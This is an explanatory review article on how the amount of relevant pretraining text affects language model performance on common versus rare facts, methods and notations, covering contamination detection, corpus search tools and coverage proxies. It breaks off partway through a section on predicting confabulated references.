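# How pretraining coverage shapes language model performance on common and rare problems

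## What pretraining coverage is and why it is uneven

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, called the pretraining corpus, and what the model can do depends in part on what that corpus contains. Pretraining coverage is the amount of material in the corpus that is relevant to a given problem. Coverage is uneven because people write far more about some things than others, and because developers choose which text to keep. Some facts, tasks and programming languages appear millions of times, while others appear only a few times or never.

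### How a model learns from text

Models process text as tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed list. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open family of models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, most of which use a list of 250,624 tokens. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare name may take several.

During pretraining, a model repeatedly receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Given "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", a trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is 1 bit if p is one half and about 10 bits if p is one in a thousand. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts the model's weights,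 the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss slightly. Four of the six K2-Horizon models were pretrained this way on 22 trillion tokens.

When people use the finished model, its weights normally stay fixed. Anything specific to the task comes from the context, which consists of the instructions, documents, examples, earlier attempts and feedback that the model receives at that moment. The model can therefore answer "Paris" either because training left the association in its weights or because a document in the context states it. The model's prior is the knowledge and habits in its weights before it receives the problem.

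After pretraining and before use, post-training turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI in *Olmo 3*. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them in two shorter stages on selected text. In post-training, they fine-tuned the models on example answers, trained them on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that leads to high-scoring answers. One variant learned to write intermediate text, known as thinking, before its final answer. According to the figures in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), post-training used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total, so most of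 the factual knowledge has to come from pretraining.

Pretraining and post-training have become less distinct. Both teams mixed instruction-style examples into training well before post-training began. Other models generated about 10 trillion of the tokens that the K2-Horizon team prepared for pretraining, so pretraining coverage now includes much text that no person wrote.

### Why models learn common material first

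Pretraining lowers the model's average loss over the whole corpus. If pattern k accounts for a share πₖ of the text and the model's loss on it is ℓₖ, this average is the sum of πₖℓₖ over all patterns. Reducing the loss on a frequent pattern therefore lowers the average more than an equal reduction on a rare one.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, show the effect on speed with a deliberately simple case. Give each pattern a single adjustable number wₖ whose ideal value is zero, and a loss of ½wₖ². Plain gradient descent with step size α then leaves, after t steps, an error of

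wₖ(t) = (1 − απₖ)ᵗ · wₖ(0).

With α = 1, 100 steps remove almost all the error on a pattern that makes up a tenth of the data, but only 1% of the error on a pattern that makes up one ten-thousandth. A much larger step size would speed up learning of the rare pattern but make learning of the common one unstable. Adam, long the usual optimizer for language models, divides each update by the typical size of its gradient, so πₖ largely cancels. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model, plain gradient descent made little or no progress on infrequent words, while Adam made progress on words of all frequencies. According to *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), a newer optimizer called Muon learns common and rare patterns more evenly than Adam does.

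Even with a better optimizer, a model's weights can store only a limited amount. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits of random data per parameter, or weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage of usable facts about invented people. They found about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit at 100 presentations. When the training data had seven junk tokens for every useful one, storage of facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. With the same share of junk but 1,000 presentations of each fact, storage was lower by a factor of only 1.3 than in junk-free training with 100 presentations.

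Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare a model's limited capacity to a knapsack. Training fills it with whatever lowers the average loss most per unit of space and leaves out almost all material below some threshold. They trained a model of 70 million parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up 20% of the mix, accuracy on them stayed near zero even after about 3,000 exposures to each one. Accuracy began to climb once their share passed roughly 30%. Allen-Zhu and Li needed only a third as many exposures when the corpus contained nothing but biographies, so the number of mentions alone doesn't predict whether a model will know something. The result also depends on what else competes for the space and on the model's size, since the threshold falls as models grow.

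Larger models seem to have an advantage partly because they retain more of what they learn. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, found that small models learn a little of a rare task each time it appears and then lose it, because updates from frequent tasks overwrite the same weights before the next example arrives. Larger models retain enough between examples to build on. Learning also got worse when the researchers kept the total number of examples the same but delivered them in widely separated bursts.

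An earlier paper, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), treats a model's abilities as many separate units that training acquires roughly in order of how often they are useful. On this view, a smooth improvement in average loss is made up of many sudden gains, with the rare skills learned last. The evidence for this is clear on an artificial task but only tentative for real language models.

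### The long tail

In most large collections of text, word frequencies approximately follow Zipf's law, which says that the word at rank r appears about 1/r as often as the most common word. The second most common word, for example, appears about half as often as the first. The law is named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, but *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) notes that Jean-Baptiste Estoup had published the pattern in 1916.

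As an example with invented numbers, suppose a corpus mentions 100,000 facts, their counts follow the law exactly, and the most common fact has a million mentions.

| Rank of the fact | Mentions | Share of all mentions, from rank 1 down to here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 8% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 12% |
| 3 | 333,333 | 15% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 24% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 62% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 81% |
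| 100,000 | 10 | 100% |

Only 1% of the facts reach the 1,000 mentions at which Allen-Zhu and Li measured full storage. The 90,000 facts with fewer than 100 mentions, 90% of the total, are the long tail of this small corpus and make up 19% of all mentions. A test that samples facts in proportion to their mentions would therefore draw about one in five questions from the tail, while a test that picks each fact with equal probability would draw nine in ten. The same model could score well on the first test and poorly on the second.

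Real text follows the law only loosely. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) fitted three versions of it to more than 30,000 books, and the best version passed a statistical test for just over 40% of the books. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* reports that counts also drop faster than 1/r among very infrequent words, so the real tail is thinner than the one in the table.

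The imbalance is visible in open corpora. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the corpus behind the OLMo-2 models. Coverage varies as sharply by language. The K2-Horizon team prepared 753 billion tokens of French and 17 billion of Bengali, Urdu, Malayalam and Filipino combined. German got 77 billion, about a tenth of the French total, but that gap reflects the team's decision to add a dedicated French collection more than the amount of German on the web.

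Researchers have no single definition of where the tail begins. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, sort long-tail knowledge by language, culture, specialist field and time. Events that happened after the developers collected their data are the extreme case, because they have no coverage at all.

### Coverage of what?

Luxembourg is mentioned 6.8 million times, but we can't tell from that count how many of the mentions give its area, or whether a model can use that fact. "Coverage" can mean four separate things.

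Coverage of the exact answer means that the corpus contains both the question and its solution. When the question is from a test, this is contamination, and a high score may reflect only recall. The K2-Horizon team searched for such overlaps and removed more than 88,000 documents, but acknowledged that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated test items. Coverage of the facts means that the corpus contains the information needed for an answer. Coverage of the method means that the corpus contains examples of the procedure, possibly applied to quite different material. Coverage of the notation or language means that the corpus includes text in the form used by the problem or required for the answer, such as Malayalam, chemical formulas or a programming language.

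Chan and colleagues use the question "Which country is larger, France or Brazil?" Small changes to it each shift mostly one kind of coverage. The entries below are plausible guesses about a web corpus, not counts.

| Version of the question | Exact answer | Facts | Method | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France or Brazil, in English | some | rich | rich | rich |
| Nauru or Tuvalu, in English | thin | thin | rich | rich |
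| Nauru or Tuvalu, copied from an online quiz with answers | rich | thin | rich | rich |
| France or Brazil, in Malayalam | thin | rich | rich | thin |
| France or Brazil, scored by a formula from one obscure paper | none | rich | thin | rich |

Familiarity can mislead models even in the easy first row. The OLMo-2 corpus mentions France about three times as often as Brazil, and Chan and colleagues found that models early in training tend to pick whichever name they have seen more. The models then tend to choose by position in the sentence, and only later, if at all, compare the countries' areas. When the researchers evened out how often each country appeared in the training text of small models, the early bias weakened and the models learned to compare areas correctly sooner. The OLMo-2 models with 13 and 32 billion parameters learned to compare areas, but those with 1 and 7 billion never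 did, despite millions of mentions of the countries involved.

Thin coverage of a method can produce the same kind of threshold as thin coverage of facts. Gu and colleagues added worked examples of calculating the slope of a line through two points to a mathematical corpus, and small models again learned almost nothing until the examples exceeded a certain share of the corpus. The coordinates allowed nearly 100 million different questions, so memorization is unlikely to explain the models' correct answers.

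Notation can also vary while the underlying problem stays the same. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests the same grammatical distinctions with common and rare words. Models handled rare words fairly well when visible grammatical markers, such as endings, revealed the answer, but did worse when the answer depended on knowing how the particular word behaves. So models can apply a well-covered rule to unfamiliar words, but only when the rule is enough to determine the answer.

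### Rarity and difficulty

A rare problem can be easy. For example, adding two small numbers in a notation invented last week is easy once the symbols are clear. Problems with ample coverage can still be hard. The corpus contains many explanations of how to factor a number into primes, but factoring one with 600 digits is still infeasible.

In practice, rarity is hard to separate from other properties. Rare words tend to differ from common ones in more than frequency, so *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) matched words for length and used only lowercase words to study frequency by itself. Rare subjects are often specialist subjects that involve longer chains of reasoning.

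There is also a deeper reason, which Huang and colleagues derive for a simplified model that learns a mixture of regression tasks. Each task needs a number of features, and each feature has a utility

u = π × λ,

where π is how often the task occurs and λ is how much the feature contributes to solving it. A complex task spreads its signal over many features, each with a small λ. A model with room for N features ends up with the N of highest utility. A feature with π = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 therefore has exactly the same standing as one with π = 0.001 and λ = 1. If the model drops both, the common but complicated task and the rare but simple one fail for the same reason, and the failure itself gives no hint of which was which.

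To separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty, researchers can keep a problem the same and change only how often it appears. Huang and colleagues did this by inserting an artificial comparison task into the pretraining data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, at frequencies from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the task at low frequency.

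In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) chose nine English grammatical patterns on which a 124-million-parameter model scored below the 50% expected from guessing. For each pattern, they replaced 1% of the model's training text with passages containing it. Accuracy improved on eight of the nine patterns. On one, it rose from 20.9% to 69.4%. On another, which involves reflexive pronouns such as "himself", it reached 78.9%, compared with 49.6% for Llama-3 70B, a model more than 500 times larger and trained on over 15 trillion tokens. About 30 example sentences were enough for most of that gain. Random synthetic text did not produce comparable gains.

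That is fairly strong evidence that some failures that look like inability come from too little exposure. However, two of the eight patterns stayed below 50%, and the ninth, where a pronoun refers to a distant noun with a misleading one close by, did not improve at all. That pattern may be hard for this kind of model, or the model may need far more examples of it. The experiment used a single small model and does not show which explanation is right.

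### Two questions

How closely does a model's performance follow its pretraining coverage? And when does extra effort at the time of use make up for thin coverage? That effort could be documents in the context, longer thinking, feedback from a program that checks the work, or more attempts.

For repeated attempts the standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

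pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is zero, the chance of at least one success is also zero, regardless of the number of attempts.

Evaluators have to estimate pass@k because they don't know p exactly. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the usual method, which is to draw n answers, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@3 is 53%. Using the observed rate of 20% as p in the simpler formula gives 49%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the n answers must be independent attempts at the same prompt, not several checks on a single answer. The measure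 also gives full credit when only one of the k answers is correct, so it greatly overstates the benefit to a user who cannot tell which answer that is.

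## How researchers measure what a model has seen

The most direct way to measure coverage is to search the training text and count what is there. Most developers keep that text private, so researchers either study the few models with public corpora or estimate coverage from indirect evidence, such as a topic's popularity or the confidence of a model's output. The indirect methods work on more models but are more prone to error.

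### Counting terms

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) compared how often numbers appear in models' training corpus with how well the models calculate with them, in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. The research group EleutherAI had trained the models on the Pile, 800 gigabytes of English text from 22 mostly academic and professional sources. The largest model, GPT-J-6B, has 6 billion parameters.

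The researchers counted how often each whole number with fewer than seven digits appeared, and how often terms appeared within five words of each other. For 23 × 18 = 414, they could look up the count for 23 alone, for 23 near 18, or for 23 near 414. They asked the models questions such as "What is 23 times 18?", usually after a few solved examples. The first number was below 100, and the second was between 1 and 50.

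To summarize the results, they sorted the numbers by count and computed a performance gap:

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the rarest tenth.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher tests 20 different first numbers, so that a tenth is two of them.

| First number | Mentions in the corpus | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 million | 96% |
| 20 | 60 million | 88% |
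| 16 others | 5 to 50 million | 45% on average |
| 67 | 4 million | 14% |
| 83 | 3 million | 22% |

Accuracy averages 92% for the top two numbers and 18% for the bottom two, a gap of 74 points. The 16 numbers in between don't affect this gap, so it could come from a steady decline or from two unusually hard numbers at the bottom.

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 35.9% of the multiplication questions correctly, with a gap of 77.6 points, and 88.2% of the addition questions, with a gap of 16.8 points. The gaps were larger, at 89.9 points for multiplication and 21.9 for addition, when the researchers sorted by how often the first number appeared near the correct answer. Even the less frequent numbers in the test appeared millions of times, so they were rare only relative to the others.

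Razeghi and colleagues reason that a model that had learned to multiply would do about equally well on 23 and 24, whereas GPT-J did more than 20 points better on 24. This is a fair test of perfect multiplication, but a model that multiplies imperfectly could fail it for other reasons. Frequent numbers are often small or round, and 10 × 18 is easier than 83 × 18 for anyone. The gap between frequent and rare numbers also depends on overall accuracy. When GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, it reached 99.6% with eight examples and the gap disappeared. The smaller gap for addition therefore doesn't prove that addition depends less on coverage, because a model that gets most questions right has less room for a gap. Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim.

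GPT-J dates from 2021, so its arithmetic performance is weak evidence of what current models can do. The method is still useful, and later studies applied it to factual questions by counting documents that mention both the subject and the answer.

### Searching trillions of tokens

A program can count a fixed list of numbers in one pass through a corpus, but it needs an index to count any phrase on demand. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built such an index for 5 trillion tokens of public text. They used a suffix array, a list of every place where a phrase could start, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows.

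Their toy example is the string "aabaca". It has six suffixes, one starting at each letter, and the index sorts them alphabetically:

| Row | Suffix | Starting position, counting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 5 |
| 2 | aabaca | 0 |
| 3 | abaca | 1 |
| 4 | aca | 3 |
| 5 | baca | 2 |
| 6 | ca | 4 |

Every occurrence of a phrase begins a suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. The suffixes that start with "a" fill rows 1 to 4, so "a" occurs four times. Only row 3 starts with "ab", so "ab" occurs once. To count a phrase, the program only has to find the first and last matching rows, which it does by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. For 1.4 trillion tokens, finding each of these two rows takes about 40 halvings.

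The real index sorts tokens instead of letters and stores only their starting positions, alongside the original text. It takes 7 bytes per token and returns a count in under 20 milliseconds on average. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text, which made searches slower, and used it on 46 terabytes of web data. They searched the data for text from 24 benchmarks and found contamination of up to 40% in one of them, the reading test SQuAD. For reading tests, they searched for the passages, which the model is given during the test anyway, so a match reveals less about the answers than a matching question and answer would.

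A phrase count doesn't show whether 1,000 mentions come from 1,000 different pages or from one page copied 1,000 times. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) describes WIMBD, a set of tools that can answer such questions about a whole corpus. WIMBD combines a search engine with programs that scan every document and tally its length, source, duplicates and other properties. The team applied WIMBD to ten corpora and found that about half the documents in RedPajama, a public reconstruction of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model, were duplicates. They also searched four of the corpora for 82 test sets. Most were absent, but RedPajama contained every test item from COPA, a benchmark on everyday cause and effect.

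*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the training data of the open OLMo models for text that matches a model's answer. It first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data. It keeps those made up of the least common tokens, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer of 450 tokens. In one case, an OLMo model solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and OLMoTrace found one of its calculation steps word for word in the post-training data.

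That example also shows why pretraining counts can be incomplete. Post-training data made up only 1.6 billion of the model's 4.6 trillion training tokens, about 0.03%, yet it contained a matching step. A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. A model could have worked out a common calculation for itself.

### What exact matching misses

All these tools look for identical strings, so a small change of wording can hide a match. In code, renaming the variables is enough. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on renamed snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name, but scored 30 to 45 points below another method on snippets longer than 15 tokens. The score is higher when a method ranks the true source nearer the top.

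Paraphrase is a bigger problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They searched the post-training data of Olmo 3 and a random 1% of its pretraining data. One model turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meaning. A second model then judged whether the closest pairs posed the same problem.

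They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, and for 76% of the problems they checked from the competition site CodeForces. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the corpus contained a function that does this with different code. MBPP's exercises are so ordinary that a large corpus would probably contain equivalents. The CodeForces result is more surprising, although easier problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

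None of the standard filters that developers use to remove test questions caught more than 6.5% of these pairs. Together, the filters caught 11% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. So when an exact search finds no matches, it shows only that the wording is absent. The search for paraphrases also makes errors, mostly by undercounting. When the researchers checked the judging model by hand, it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of unrelated pairs and missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem covers only part of the other.

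The study also found that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, was in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team had reported results on that benchmark and has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the overlap only because the team publishes its post-training data. Even a complete copy of a closed model's pretraining corpus would not reveal this kind of exposure, because it comes from post-training data.

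### Comparing word frequencies

Instead of looking for particular phrases, researchers can ask whether a corpus as a whole uses words in roughly the same proportions as a benchmark. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, a paper first titled *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, measure this with unigram cross-entropy:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w).

Here Q(w) is the word w's share of the benchmark's words, and P(w) is its share of the corpus. Each word gets a score of −log₂ P(w), just as each token does in the pretraining loss, and the measure is the average of these scores weighted by Q(w). A low value means the benchmark's words are common in the corpus. Computing it doesn't require a trained model.

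Kim and colleagues trained models with 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion parameters from scratch. They used the same procedure each time but varied the training corpus among four English web corpora (C4, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and OpenWebText). Across ten benchmarks, models did better on a benchmark when their training corpus had a lower UCE for it.

This was true even for corpora with weaker reputations. Developers generally regard DCLM and FineWeb-Edu as better than the older C4, but C4 had the lower UCE on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, and models trained on it scored higher there. All four corpora contained nearly all of the benchmarks' vocabulary, but the words appeared more often in some than in others. Checking only whether the words were present would have shown almost no difference.

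Contamination could produce the same pattern, because a corpus that contains the test questions will also share their vocabulary. Kim and colleagues searched samples of the corpora for any 13 consecutive words from the benchmarks and found matches for under 0.3% of items on most benchmarks. The relationship also held on three tests with almost no matches. Like the standard filters, this search misses paraphrases, so exact copies of the questions are an unlikely explanation, but exposure to reworded ones is still possible.

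UCE ignores word order. "France is larger than Brazil" and "Brazil is larger than France" have the same word counts, although only one is true. UCE failed to rank the corpora correctly on tests of grammar, mathematics and languages other than English. The main results also come from models without post-training, which answered multiple-choice questions by assigning a probability to each option, so it is unsurprising that word frequencies matter. It is not yet known whether they matter as much for a model that has gone through post-training and reasons before answering.

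### Regressions across many models

Training a model for every combination of corpus and model size would be very expensive. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) instead compared 92 existing open-weight models without post-training, ranging from 11 million to 110 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded its size, architecture, number of training tokens, and the shares of its corpus that came from the web, code, books, reference works and academic writing. They trained a regression program to predict benchmark scores from these features and tested it on models excluded from its training data.

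The extra features improved predictions on all 12 benchmarks, reducing the average error by 3% to 28% compared with using only model size and number of tokens. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 points. The share of code in the corpus was one of the most important features. Models trained on more than about 20–25% code tended to score higher on programming but lower on several tests of language and everyday reasoning. A share of 15–25% looked like the best compromise.

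Many of the 92 models had incomplete records of their training data, so the researchers also estimated its composition from text the models generated. They sampled 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model without a prompt and sorted them by type. For models with known data, the share of web-like text in these samples correlated closely with the real share (r = 0.916). The method requires a model that will write freely without a prompt. A chat model with post-training and a fixed conversation format may produce text that resembles its post-training data more than its pretraining corpus.

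These regressions describe a corpus in very broad terms. A corpus that is 20% code could contain ten programs in a particular language or ten million. The 92 models also differ in many ways, and developers are more likely to release models that turned out well. Teams that add more code may have better engineers or newer methods, and the regression can attribute some of that advantage to the code.

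### Proxies for closed models

Outsiders don't have access to the training corpus of most of the strongest models, or to a reliable description of what it contains. So they rely on proxies, which are public or observable quantities that should rise and fall with coverage.

Researchers usually estimate how much of a programming language a model has seen from the amount of public code in that language. Some count GitHub repositories, including for deliberately strange "esoteric" languages, and others count tokens in The Stack, a public collection of code. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) used token counts in The Stack to support their assumption that models know CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips, better than the more obscure TVM IR. Such counts are easy to check and probably reliable when one language has hundreds of times as much code as another.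 They are much less reliable for small differences, because a developer may remove duplicates, add private code or generate more examples in a rare language without changing the public count.

Researchers often use the number of views of a Wikipedia page as a proxy for how often a model has seen a person, place or product. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested this proxy against counts of mentions in the 7.4 trillion training tokens of two OLMo 3 models. They selected the 200 most mentioned and 200 least mentioned entities of each of five types, such as people and products, and measured how well the ranking by page views agreed with the ranking by mentions. They used a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for no relationship.

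| Entities compared | Average correlation between page views and mentions |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.76 |
| The most mentioned | 0.41 |
| The least mentioned | 0.10 |

Page views can thus separate famous entities from obscure ones, but they barely help rank the obscure ones. The overall correlation probably overstates how well page views work as a proxy, because the study left out entities in the middle, where the two groups would be harder to tell apart. Correlations also tend to fall within any narrow group, which may explain part of the drop within the famous and obscure groups. Even so, page views are a poor way to distinguish an entity with 10 mentions from one with 100, and much of the long tail lies in that range.

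Mozafari and colleagues got slightly better results by asking the larger OLMo model which of two entities was more popular and turning its answers into a ranking. The ranking's correlation with mention counts was 0.80 overall and 0.31 among the least mentioned entities. Researchers can also use this method on a closed model, but they can't check whether it works as well there.

The confidence of a model's output is another possible sign of familiarity. Researchers can measure it with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities p(v):

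h = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

The entropy h of a model's next-token distribution is zero when the model is certain of the next token and log 2 when two tokens are equally likely. Redko and colleagues asked two models to write the same seven operations in CUDA and in TVM IR, then averaged h over all the tokens in the code. The average for gpt-oss-120b was 0.058 in CUDA and 0.099 in TVM IR, and for Qwen3-Coder-Next it was 0.101 and 0.160. Both models were less certain in TVM IR on every operation.

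This fits the public code counts, but Redko and colleagues note that it doesn't identify the source of the difference. A language can have low entropy because its rules leave few choices, or because its programs contain long stretches of boilerplate. A model can also be confident but wrong. The calculation also requires the model's probabilities, which some providers of closed models don't reveal.

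Researchers can also give a model the beginning of a text and check whether it reproduces the rest. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) did this with the first 40% of the words in well-known riddles. It scored nine models from 0 to 1 on how much of the original wording they matched, and their averages ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6. All nine completed the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth", while no model could complete some of the others.

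Reproducing a long, distinctive passage word for word is good evidence that a model saw it, but failing to do so is weak evidence that it didn't, since a model can learn a fact or a method without remembering the wording. Some models also refuse to reproduce text. When *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave models the first 40% of code changes from a benchmark, Claude Opus 5 refused in a third of cases. The study also measured how well the models continued code written before and after their training cutoffs. Newer code from the same projects is a useful comparison because a model that can complete it must be guessing from the context.

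Dates can provide stronger evidence that a model has not seen a problem, but newer models soon have training cutoffs later than a benchmark's problems. Only one of the 4,404 requests in the *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* benchmark was newer than the earliest training cutoff in the study.

### Correlation and cause

Even with a perfect proxy for what a model has seen, researchers would struggle to tell whether the model fails on a problem because the problem is rare or because it is difficult. Test writers might also ask clearer questions about common subjects. Several of these teams therefore changed the models' training data.

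Kim and colleagues ranked the documents in DCLM by how well their words matched a group of seven benchmarks. They then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens each, drawn from the best-matching 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of documents or from an unfiltered sample. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose with each stricter selection, by about 14 points per bit of reduction in UCE. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no consistent trend. Most of the gain remained when the researchers removed documents that overlapped with the test questions. In one matched comparison, it fell from 4.1 points to 3.4.

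This experiment is better evidence than a comparison between different corpora, because all the documents came from one source. But a filter that selects for vocabulary also selects for topic and style. A document full of a science test's vocabulary probably also explains some science. So the experiment shows that training on better-matched documents helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of word frequencies.

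Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on paraphrases of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Fine-tuning on texts from the corpus that were merely similar to MuSR problems made almost no difference. When paraphrases made up only 4 in every 10,000 training examples, the researchers' estimate of their natural rate, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. But they had found no paraphrases of MuSR in the part of the corpus they searched, so the experiment shows how much such exposure could raise a score, without showing that it had raised Olmo 3's.

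Liu and colleagues checked two of the patterns from the regression on 92 models by training models with 460 million parameters on different data mixtures. The results for code agreed with the regression, but those for web text agreed only in part. The regression had linked more web text to worse results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but by one measure a model trained on 50% web text did slightly better than one trained on 30%.

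The most direct way to test whether the number of documents that mention a fact affects a model's performance is to remove those documents and train the model again. Each test requires another training run, so researchers usually use small models. Huang and colleagues found that larger models learn more from the same number of rare examples, so tests on small models probably overestimate how many mentions a large model needs.

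## Rare facts: missing, or stored but not recalled

A model that gets a rare fact wrong may have no usable record of it in its weights, or it may have stored the fact but fail to recall it. Early studies usually treated such errors as missing knowledge. In tests of the strongest recent models on facts from Wikipedia, most errors are failures of recall. It is less clear whether this holds for facts that appear on only a few obscure pages.

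### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared models' accuracy on factual questions with the number of relevant training documents. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used an entity linker, a program that matches names to database entries, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" counted as the same person.

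A document can mention Dante and Florence without giving his birthplace. To see how often this happens, the researchers took 300 questions and read one of the counted documents for each. A third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant, for a precision of about 60%. Looking for both names was still useful, because among questions where the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count for either name alone no longer correlated with accuracy.

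The largest model in the study was BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, its accuracy rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents went from 10 to 10,000. Accuracy also rose with model size, and on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the version with 560 million parameters.

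Questions about rare facts are not harder to understand than other questions. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by looking at how well people had answered a second set of questions, Natural Questions, with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, probably because obscure subjects have shorter articles and people ask simpler questions about them. Models that received the right paragraph showed the same pattern. The comparison doesn't show that the answers are equally easy to memorize, because people could read the text instead of answering from memory.

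The researchers then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the web corpus C4, chose 100 questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted all the documents relevant to them, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions with few, because the original model already answered those poorly.

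This is good evidence that the documents themselves matter. But the deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which may explain a small part of the drop. The experiment also compares all the documents with none, so it doesn't measure how much a model gains from 1,000 documents instead of 10.

### How large would a model have to be?

On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size (R² = 0.98). Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match people or a strong system trained for the task.

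The forecast assumes that nothing changes except size. The largest models of the time trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while recent ones train on tens of trillions. Accuracy also can't follow a straight line indefinitely, because it can't exceed 100%.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted an S-shaped curve that includes both the size of the model and the frequency of the topic. They asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. An automated system checked the title, authors, year and other details of each reference and gave it a score from 0 to 1. The curve is

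quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

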